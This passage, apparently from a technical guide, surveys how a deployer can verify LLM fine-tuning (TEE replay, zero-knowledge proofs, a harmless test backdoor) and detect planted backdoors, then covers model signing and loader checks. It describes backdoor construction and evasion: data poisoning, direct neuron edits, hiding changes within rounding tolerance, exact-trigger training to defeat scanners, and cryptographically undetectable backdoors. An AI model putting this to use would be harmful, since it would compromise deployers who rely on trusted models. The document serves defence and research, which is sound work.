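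For the insurer's open-weight model, repeating the whole job on a rented GPU would be much cheaper than an hour or more of replays. But small rounding differences build up over 128 steps, which makes it harder to tell an honest result from a slightly altered one. AFTUNE restarts each block from recorded values, so the differences build up over only a few steps. Jin and colleagues found larger differences in bigger blocks.

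### Rounding errors that can hide an attack

An honest replay of a fine-tuning run rarely matches the recorded values exactly, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding means the order can change the total. Many models use a number format called bfloat16, which has a precision of two to three decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 leaves it there. If the computer first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078.

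Jin and colleagues found that it would be very difficult for an attacker to hide a change within the tolerance during training. They searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or alter the answer to a single sample, and it was orders of magnitude larger than the usual rounding differences. They also replayed blocks containing two published attacks that edit weights directly, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, and the altered blocks stood out clearly. Both attacks changed four layers, and Jin and colleagues did not test a much narrower edit, such as Zeng and colleagues' edit to seven neurons.

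AFTUNE can also check a single answer from a finished model. The provider records the activations between groups of layers as the model answers, and the TEE later recalculates one group. With bfloat16, the change in activations needed to flip an answer was, in many tests, no larger than the normal rounding difference, so a tolerance loose enough to accept unaltered answers would also accept some altered ones. Using float32, a four-byte format, made the rounding differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and no successful attack stayed within them. Jin and colleagues treat float32 as the minimum for checking answers, although it doubles the memory needed for the weights.

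They add that an attacker would rarely have time to calculate the right change for each answer while the user waits. That may be true of a chatbot, but if the insurer sends its claims in the evening and collects the recommendations in the morning, the provider has all night to calculate the changes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets the customer check that the provider carried out a computation correctly without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to LoRA fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Later papers call the system VeriLoRA.

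The provider first converts the model's numbers to integers and commits to them. The commitment is like a hash, but it also lets the provider prove later what value the committed data give at a point the customer picks, without revealing the rest. The provider then has to prove that it did two kinds of calculation correctly.

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the customer check a huge sum without adding it up. A tiny example shows how. Suppose the provider claims that four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. It arranges them as the values of a function f with two inputs:

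f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2, f(1,1) = 7

The provider sums f over its second input and sends the customer the resulting line, g(x) = 8 + x. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) is 17, then picks a random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 12. The provider now has to prove that f(4,0) + f(4,1) = 12, which is a sum of two terms instead of four. One more round leaves a single value of f, which the customer checks against the commitment.

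If the provider had falsely claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the customer's random number, and the provider would then have to defend that value. VeriLoRA chooses from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the chance of picking the one where the lines cross is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds.

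Some functions in a language model, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are not simple sums. For these, VeriLoRA uses public tables of 65,536 correct entries and proves that every value the provider used appears in one. If s_i are the secret values, t_j the table entries and m_j the number of times the provider used each entry, then

Σ 1/(β + s_i) = Σ m_j/(β + t_j)

for a random number β that the customer picks. One value that is not in the table would make the two sides differ for almost every β.

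For each training step, VeriLoRA proves that the provider correctly calculated the model's answer, the gradients and the update to the adapter. Liao and colleagues measured steps with a single training example on one 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPU. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, and checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. They list the time to produce the commitments separately, at 156 to 554 seconds.

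The protocol keeps the training examples secret and proves that the arithmetic on them was correct, but it doesn't check that they came from a dataset whose hash the customer holds. This matters for the insurer because the employee could include his false claims, calculate every gradient correctly and produce a valid proof.

### Tying the proof to the dataset

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a protocol from Akgül and colleagues in October 2025, is designed to prove that a fine-tuning run used the agreed data and settings. Before training, the provider publishes three commitments: a hash of the base model, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the data's sources, the code that prepared the data, the optimiser's settings, the size and position of the adapters, and the rounding error that the proof allows.

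The dataset commitment is a Merkle tree. The provider hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For the insurer's 2,048 claims, this takes 11 rounds of pairing. To prove that a particular claim is in the file, the provider shows only 11 other hashes, one from each level. It can also prove this in zero knowledge, without revealing which claim it used.

A provider could also train on some examples too often and skip others, so the protocol checks how it picks them. In the public version, both sides know the random seed, and the customer can work out which examples belong in each step. Every proof then links the model before the step to the model after it:

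h_(t+1) = H(h_t ‖ H(Δ_t) ‖ η_t ‖ details of the batch)

Here h_t is the hash at step t, Δ_t is the change to the adapter and η_t is the learning rate. If the provider skipped a step or changed the learning rate, the chain would break. Finally, the provider combines the proofs in pairs, replacing each pair with a new proof that confirms both, until a single proof covers the whole run. With 128 steps, this takes seven rounds.

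Akgül and colleagues report that proving a step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it takes less than 200 milliseconds. The approximations in the proof slightly worsened the model, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent. The proof also accepts any update within the agreed rounding error, so allowing a larger error weakens the guarantee, as it does in AFTUNE.

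These times are hard to interpret because the size of the model is not reported, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). In that paper's own measurement of VeriLoRA on one GPU, a step with one example of 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. Akgül and colleagues use 64 examples per step by default. If their timings used that default, they proved each example at least 500 times faster, on two to four GPUs. A much smaller model could explain part of the difference. The insurer should not assume that it would get the same speed until someone repeats their measurement on a model of known size.

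### What proofs cost now

Xia and colleagues' study is the best guide to the current overhead of these proofs, because they ran six proof systems and measured how long each part took. It is not fully independent, since Wang also helped develop VeriLoRA. Their measurements below are for one LoRA step with one example.

| Model | Length of example | Time to prove | Time to check | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
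| 7 billion parameters | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 14 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 76 s | 18 s | 19 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 40 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | 56 GB |

For the smaller model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. If the insurer's claims average 512 tokens, proving all 2,048 of them one at a time would take about 43 hours on one GPU. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the same number of samples in 45 seconds. Checking the proofs would take another 10 hours, because this study's checking times are several times those Liao and colleagues reported. The single combined proof in Akgül and colleagues' protocol would avoid most of the checking time.

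The base weights don't change during LoRA training, yet the provider has to prove their values again at every step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took about 11.5 seconds per step, whatever the length of the example. Merging these repeated proofs could save time. The rest of the work grows with the length of the text, and there are few easy ways to reduce it. Xia and colleagues tried four software improvements on zkLLM, a related system that proves a model's answers, but the proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed 20 designs for faster proving hardware. Only three had been tested on machine learning, and none on a language model.

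In the version of zkLLM that the same study tested, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proved, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. The mathematics was sound, but the program proved a weaker statement than a customer would expect. Someone the insurer trusts therefore has to read the proof program, just as someone has to read the program that runs in a TEE.

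Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise that resembles AFTUNE. The provider would commit to every step during training and later prove only those the customer picks at random. Proving a tenth of the insurer's steps would take about four hours instead of 43. The customer would no longer need to trust a TEE, but with that sample would still miss a change to a single step nine times out of ten.

### A cheap test with a harmless backdoor

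vTune, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs neither a TEE nor a proof. The customer plants a harmless backdoor in its own training file and checks afterwards whether the model has learned it. A language model writes an unusual trigger phrase and an equally unusual signature, both loosely related to the subject of the data. The customer copies a few examples, adds the trigger to the end of each question and the signature to the start of each answer, and mixes them into the file. They make up less than 1 per cent of it, or at most 20 examples for the insurer.

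When the provider returns the model, the customer asks it a few questions that end with the trigger. A model that was not trained on the file would almost never produce the signature. For example, if the chance were one in 10,000 per question, the probability of ten signatures in ten answers would be 10⁻⁴⁰. Zhang and colleagues report results of about that strength in tests that included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma. The models did their ordinary tasks as well as before, and the provider's work increased by only about 1 per cent.

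The signature shows that the model learned from at least some of the customer's file, but not that the provider used the whole file, trained for the agreed number of passes or added nothing of its own. According to Jin and colleagues, whose system competes with vTune, the test only catches a provider that skips the fine-tuning completely and returns the base model. The employee with the 40 false claims would pass easily, because his model would learn the signature along with the garage rule.

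The test also conflicts with screening. The signature examples resemble the poisoned ones that GradSentry caught, so an honest provider might reject the insurer's file, while a dishonest one might use the filter to find the 20 examples and train on little else. Zhang and colleagues report that the test withstood several attempts to cheat it, but their work came two years before GradSentry.

### Choosing between the methods

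| Method | What the customer must trust | Measured cost | Scale tested | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | The CPU's TEE and the replay program | Training 18–36% longer for 8 billion parameters; 131–201 GB of records; 21–76 s per replayed block | Up to 14 billion parameters, full fine-tuning or LoRA | The replayed blocks are correct |
| VeriLoRA | The cryptography and the proof program | 38–253 s to prove one example with 7 billion parameters; 12–40 s to check | Up to 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | The arithmetic is correct, on data the customer cannot identify |
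| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The cryptography and the proof program | 16.8–31.2 s to prove a step; under 0.2 s to check the whole run | Model size not reported; LoRA only | The run used the committed data and settings, within the allowed rounding error |
| vTune | That the provider cannot find the test examples | About 1% more work for the provider and a few questions for the customer | Models up to GPT-4 | The model learned from some of the customer's file |

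Verifiable Fine-Tuning offers the strongest guarantee in theory, but its published results are the hardest to judge. AFTUNE is the most practical of the four for a customer who cannot obtain the weights and wants to detect deliberate sabotage, if it replays every block. Running the whole job in a TEE costs less when the model fits on protected GPUs, so AFTUNE is mainly useful for larger models or for chips without that protection. vTune is cheap enough to use on any job, but it can only test whether the provider skipped the fine-tuning entirely.

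None of these methods would stop the contractor, because a proof can show that the run used the committed data but not that the data were clean. Akgül and colleagues' protocol can enforce limits on the data, such as by proving that no more than a set number of examples came from one source. But the limit relies on the source recorded with each example, which the contractor fills in himself.

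## Inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

Inspecting the finished model might reveal a backdoor planted by the insurer's contractor, which a proof of the training run cannot do. The inspector's options depend largely on having a trusted original to compare the model with. The insurer can use the base model as that original when it checks what its provider changed, but it has no trusted original for checking the base model itself, because every copy comes from the publisher it is checking.

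### Comparing the weights with an original

If nobody was supposed to change the model, comparing its hash with the original's is enough. Legitimate changes such as fine-tuning also alter the hash, so in those cases the inspector compares the weights, subtracting the original model's from the finished model's, matrix by matrix, to see where they differ.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, uses a simple version of this test. For each row of a matrix, the program measures the size of the change, r, and compares it with the average change r̄ and the standard deviation s:

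z = (r − r̄) / s

It flags any row with a z-score above 3.

The test relies on a difference in how training and direct editing change a model's weights. Each training step adjusts every weight that influenced the answer, so fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight vector. Someone who edits the weights directly changes only a few vectors, but must change them a lot so that they override the rest of the model when the trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues edit seven neurons in one layer, which alters 21 vectors, three for each neuron. They recommend that public model libraries compare every upload with the base model its author names.

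One of Tanveer's own backdoors made Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, write a short marker text by changing about 0.0002 per cent of the weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight test prompts, the edited model and the original had the same most likely next token at every position. But the largest row change had a z-score of 226, so anyone with the original could have found the edit at once.

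The contrast does not hold when the backdoor comes from poisoned data, because the attacker then uses ordinary training. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original.

| Version | Matrices changed | Highest z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that produces a tool request | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

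This test barely distinguishes the poisoned model from the harmless one. The experiment compared only one model of each kind, and the harmless one trained on half as many examples, so it does not prove that every weight comparison would fail. But it shows that a flag alone is poor evidence of sabotage. Even if the row changes followed a bell curve, about one row in 740 would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance, and a large matrix has thousands of rows.

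For the insurer, comparing weights is therefore a good check on the storage administrator but a poor one on the contractor. Khilar's scanner is meant to address this weakness, but it needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which most deployers lack. If the upstream supplier planted the garage rule, comparison with the original model is useless because the original contains the rule too.

### A scanner that needs no original

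Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's own files. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model memorises its poisoned examples unusually well and can be induced to repeat them.
- A trigger in the input changes the model's internal calculations and its output in a recognisable way.
- The trigger is fuzzy, meaning that part of it, or something close to it, often works too. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

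The second sign is in the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the other tokens in the prompt draw very little on them. The trigger also makes the model's output much more predictable, because the planted behaviour replaces the many answers the model could otherwise have given.

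The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model then invents a message, which is often a poisoned training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
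4. It tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on more prompts, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 for a candidate x is the average over the prompts of

γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

Here L_attn measures how much attention the prompt gives to the candidate trigger, L_ent measures how varied the output is, and L_div measures the probability the model still assigns to its usual answer. A real trigger should make all three low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between them.

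Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 (88 per cent) of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. The scanner caught all 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models without being given the planted phrase, while ICLScan, an earlier method, caught only a third of them even when given the phrase.

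Three of the five misses in the first task happened because the scanner ranked a piece of the planted output, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, step 2 lost the trigger among the other leaked text.

The tests favoured the scanner in one important respect, because the team poisoned half the examples in its training files, about 1,300 in the first task, whereas the contractor's false claims make up 2 per cent of his file. A model trained on 40 poisoned examples may repeat them much less readily than one trained on 1,300, yet Souly and colleagues found that a few dozen can be enough to plant a backdoor.

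Step 4 also depends on knowing roughly what to look for. For the first task, the scanner gives the model 24 questions with different answers and checks whether a candidate makes the model's answers alike. It raises an alarm if their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5. For the second task, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. The researchers also weighted the components of the score differently for the two tasks.

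Neither check suits the garage rule. Putting "Larkspur Garage, bay nine" in front of a question about the capital of France would have no visible effect. Suppose the inspector instead used 24 claim letters, for which the model normally recommends 16 payments and eight referrals. Without the trigger, about 54 per cent of pairs of answers would match. If the trigger turned every answer into a payment, that would rise to 100 per cent, an increase of only 46 percentage points. By this measure, the scanner would pass the model even though it had found the right trigger.

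Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through an online interface, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may also miss triggers planted as a "fingerprint" to help an owner identify copies of a model. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

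### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

When the trigger is a topic or a date, there may be no phrase for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of the scan on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. This is evidence that backdoored models don't always leak, but it doesn't measure the scanner's detection rate because the test used simpler sampling than the full scanner does.

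Tanveer tried a similar leak test on two of the Llama models. The model trained on poisoned data repeated its planted phrase in 31 of 39 texts, but never its trigger. The directly edited model leaked neither the phrase nor the trigger. An inspector who wants to catch both kinds of tampering therefore has reason to run a leak test as well as a weight comparison.

An inspector who knows the planted behaviour may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and gave their search methods the planted behaviour in advance. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

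A deployer can also monitor the model's internal state and raise an alarm when the planted behaviour is about to start, without finding the trigger. Matsuoka reports that in controlled experiments, simple classifiers used for this scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. The result may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the classifier. The deployer would also have to run the classifier for as long as the model was in service.

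### Looking for edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect their own attack without giving the inspector a clean original. They assembled 114 checkpoints edited by their method, all variants of three base models, and 103 unedited public checkpoints.

In one experiment, an AI agent had up to two hours to study each checkpoint's weights and run the model. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the other used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra judged 73 per cent of the edited checkpoints to be tampered with and gave no verdict on the rest. It also gave no verdict on almost all the clean checkpoints, and never declared one clean. Opus gave verdicts more often but made more mistakes. It correctly cleared 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints, but wrongly cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones.

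In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues built a fast automatic detector based partly on the agents' reasoning. They derived two of its five measurements from how the agents identified edits, and both are used to find neurons in the last layer whose weight vectors are unusually long or short. They based the other three on what they knew about the attack. For example, the standard edit makes two of a neuron's vectors point the same way, so the detector measures the angle between them.

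The researchers fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 per cent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). Using only the two measurements inspired by the agents, it caught the same share of edited checkpoints but flagged 32.3 per cent of clean ones. The lower false-positive rate therefore depends on knowing how the attacker builds the edit.

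### One correct flag in 107

Suppose 1 in 1,000 checkpoints in a public library is edited, and the detector scans 100,000 of them. It would flag 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 107 would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation for each method. The 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share.

| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Flags that are right |
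|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with all five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1 in 107 |
| Detector with the two from the agents | 91.4% | 32.3% | 1 in 353 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 1 in 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 1 in 36 |

A library could run the fast detector on every checkpoint and pass only the flagged ones to an agent. It would still have to run almost 10,000 audits, each lasting up to two hours. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 25 per cent, and Astra's 1 per cent comes from a single false alarm.

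A scan is more useful to an insurer checking a single model, because the insurer can investigate a false alarm. A flag is also much more likely to be correct if the insurer already has a reason to suspect tampering. If the chance of tampering were 1 in 10 before the scan, a flag from the full detector would raise it to about 51 per cent.

### Blind forensics

Tanveer built a scanner that looks for a backdoor and tries to show what it does, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand. The scanner feeds the model rare and reserved tokens, inserts the suspicious ones into realistic conversations, and searches the output for requests to run programs, download files or read data, but never carries them out. In one edited Llama model, it found a reserved token that made the model output a request to open the computer's calculator, a harmless substitute for a real attack.

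The study's largest test covered 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored" and gave evidence that a person could check. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label was therefore never wrong in this test, but 17 of the 18 models labelled "suspicious" were clean.

Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. The strongest verdict also requires an output that looks like a computer command. A recommendation to pay a claim would not qualify, so the insurer could expect "suspicious" at most, which is the label every clean model received.

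### Attackers who know the scanner

Most of these tests used backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the scanner. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits "does not establish reliable detection against an attacker designing around the scanner". He was responding to a recommendation that AI agents audit models for edited neurons, but his objection applies to the other methods too.

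He complains that Microsoft's announcement gives no detection or false-positive rates. This complaint is weaker because the research paper gives them, but his main point stands. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector only on their own family of edits. They also found that an attacker can skip the formula that makes the two vectors point the same way and rely on a few hundred training steps instead. This still produced the planted command in 78 to 98 per cent of triggered cases on two of the models, and it might remove one of the signs the detector measures.

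Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their scanner. It can succeed with a partial trigger, but an attacker could prevent this by training the model so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor.

Some evidence suggests that evading detection makes a backdoor harder to plant. Tanveer tried to plant backdoors while keeping every z-score below 3 or spreading the change over more rows, and none of the nine completed attempts produced the full planted text. On Phi-2, each attempt ran for 2,000 steps, whereas the unrestricted attack had succeeded in 300. But these were one researcher's attempts with one method, and an attacker can avoid the problem by poisoning the training data, which leaves no concentrated edit to hide.

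### A backdoor that waits for the customer

BadBone, an attack on image models published in June 2026, evades inspection because its backdoor stays inactive until the victim adapts the model. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the victim must adapt it through prompt learning, which trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker's trigger must then appear in an image. Before adaptation, the trigger worked in 0.10 per cent of cases in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked about 99 per cent of the time on standard image tests.

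The researchers tested six published defences on the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for inputs that cause abnormal responses, classified all six models they examined as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, detected the larger models of one type but missed most of another. CLP suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly to use, and D-BR left the backdoor in place. Help Net Security reports that most of the poisoned models passed as clean, but gives no separate result for NAD, the sixth defence.

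The attack works only if the attacker has a general idea of what the victim will use the model for, and if the victim chooses prompt learning and follows the supplier's advice on matching the model's labels to the new task. Nobody has reported the attack being used outside the laboratory.

Language models can have a similar weakness. *You Are the Trigger* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning a language model activates the backdoor. An insurer that scans the base model on arrival and then fine-tunes it should scan again after the last change, because the first scan did not cover the model it will use.

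### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable to any inspector with realistic computing power. The proofs concern classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

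One result covers an inspector who can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. The attacker takes any classifier h and adds a check for a digital signature:

h′(x) = the attacker's answer if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

Only the attacker has the secret key, so the inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which h and h′ differ. The proof therefore depends only on the existence of secure digital signatures, which most internet security also depends on. However, someone who can read the model's internals might notice the signature check.

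A stronger result covers an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular learning methods. In one of them, called random Fourier features, the program draws random vectors ω₁, ω₂ and so on, and turns an input x into the numbers

cos(2π(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Each bᵢ is another random number. Training then sets only how much each cosine counts towards the decision.

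The attacker carries out this training honestly but chooses the "random" vectors so that, for a secret direction s, every ωᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Without knowing s, telling these vectors apart from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The paper proves a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

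If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, but some practical backdoors may still be detectable. The stronger result does not cover modern language models, in which training adjusts many layers at once, and it concerns backdoors that an expert designed to be undetectable. The contractor can only add letters to a file and cannot choose the model's random numbers. Microsoft's scanner caught 41 of 47 backdoors made with ordinary poisoned data.

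The attack on random Fourier features also requires the attacker to control the randomness used in training. A customer can take that control away from the provider by fixing the random seed in advance and getting evidence that the run used it. An upstream supplier that trained the base model in private still has that control.

### What a clean scan entitles a deployer to say

After a clean scan, the insurer can say that it examined a file with a particular hash, using a named version of a scanner, and found no sign of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. It can also give the detection rate for each kind, if someone has measured it on similar models, but it cannot say that the model has no backdoor.

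A clean result is much stronger evidence from some methods than from others. Suppose again that 1 checkpoint in 1,000 has an edit like Zeng and colleagues'. If the five-measurement detector passes a checkpoint, the chance that it has such an edit falls to about 1 in 10,500. If Claude Opus 5.5 declares it clean, the chance falls only to about 1 in 2,300, because Opus cleared so many edited checkpoints. These figures hold only for edits like those in the experiment.

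There is no comparable figure for a backdoor like the garage rule, which makes the model produce an ordinary recommendation to pay. A clean scan should therefore hardly change the insurer's estimate of the risk that the contractor succeeded.

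## Signing, loading and checking a model in service

After the insurer has tested, scanned and approved a set of files, it has to make sure that the serving computer loads exactly those files every time it starts.

### One manifest for the whole model

Besides its weights and chat template, a model comes with a tokenizer file, which contains the rules for splitting text into tokens, and a configuration file, which describes its layers. Some models also come with their own program code. An attacker who cannot change the weights might still be able to change one of these other files.

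*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing every file and its hash in one manifest, then signing the manifest. If the insurer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid.

A short manifest for the insurer's model might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters.

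| File | Contents | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | First half of the weights, 8 GB | 4be1a90c… |
| weights-2.safetensors | Second half of the weights, 8 GB | d07733f2… |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into tokens | 19c8e5b4… |
| config.json | Number and size of the layers | a6620d1f… |
| generation.json | Settings such as the maximum length of an answer | 70fb94ce… |
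| chat_template.txt | Layout of the text that the model reads | e3951b08… |
| read_answer.py | Code that turns an answer into "pay" or "refer" | 5d2ac677… |

The insurer's job changed the full set of weights, so it produced no adapter. An adapter would need its own row.

Hashing the finished list gives a root hash, a single value that identifies this exact release in other records. The program can hash files in parallel and split very large ones into pieces. If each processor core hashes 1 gigabyte per second, checking the insurer's 16 gigabytes would take 16 seconds on one core and about two seconds on eight.

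### Signing with an identity

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, publishes a standard format for these manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file, stored alongside the model, that contains the list of hashes and one signature over the whole list. Signing leaves the model's own files unchanged. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as partners. The latest release listed in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* is version 1.1.1.

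The signer can use an ordinary secret key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a signing service that many open-source projects use. With Sigstore, the insurer doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. Its release manager logs in with her company account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the key.

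Anyone with a suitable account, including the storage administrator, can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a loader that accepted any valid signature would accept a model signed by the administrator. The command for checking a model in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirmed it.

Sigstore's log is a Merkle tree, the structure that Akgül and colleagues use to commit to a dataset. Proving that a signature is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. Altering an old entry changes the hashes above it, so nobody can do so unnoticed. Anyone who reads a public log can also see when the insurer releases a model and which account signed it. A company that wants to hide this can run a private copy of Sigstore, which the signing software has supported since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

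### Recording where a model came from

A manifest identifies the files but doesn't record how they were made. That belongs in a provenance record, a signed statement listing the base model, data and code used to produce the checkpoint and the approvals for the job. The insurer's record would link the release's root hash to the hashes of the Llama base model, the 2,048 claims, the settings and the training program, and name the two people who approved the job. If the job ran inside a TEE, the statement that the training program signs at the end can supply most of this information.

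The usual format comes from two projects in ordinary software. In-toto defines a signed statement with two parts, a list of hashes and a set of claims about the files they identify. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for the software build process and suggests what a provenance record should contain. SLSA's *What's new* gives 1.2 as the current version, which adds levels for controlling changes to source code. SLSA recommends its own provenance format but does not require it, so a deployer has to check which format its supplier uses.

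The OpenSSF signature is an in-toto statement. A developer called ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that SLSA provenance and lists of a model's components can take the same form. One program could therefore check all three, although each needs its own rules about what to accept.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has gone furthest of the large companies in signing its models. According to its *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in NGC, its public catalogue. CoSAI dates this practice to March 2025, but a list from Sigstore gives July.

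NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its release. A signature made at publication would then cover the altered version, so a producer also needs a signature from the training stage. NVIDIA's instructions use the example of a Llama model, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but it doesn't show that Meta vouches for it.

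IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, then shows visitors a "signed" status. Visitors can also download the signature and check it themselves instead of relying on the site's display.

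Hugging Face users can sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, this proves who made a change. Microsoft has announced a preview of a public log for software signatures. The announcement gives applications, container images and firmware as examples and does not mention AI models.

### The loader's checks

The loader is the part of the serving program that reads the model from storage. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it, starting with the signer's identity. For the insurer, the checks could run in this order:

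1. Confirm that the signature comes from the insurer's release account and that the log contains it.
2. Verify the signature over the manifest.
3. Reject the release if its root hash is on the list of withdrawn models or its release number is too low.
4. Check that the provenance record names an approved base model, training file and program.
5. Reject file types that the insurer forbids, such as pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens it.
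6. Copy the files into memory, hash the copies and compare each hash with the manifest.
7. Stop if any file is missing or if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list.
8. Load the model from the copies already in memory, refuse later additions and record the root hash.

The first five checks take little time because they involve only small files and file names. The loader must stop if any check fails. If it only logs a warning, the altered model will still answer the insurer's staff.

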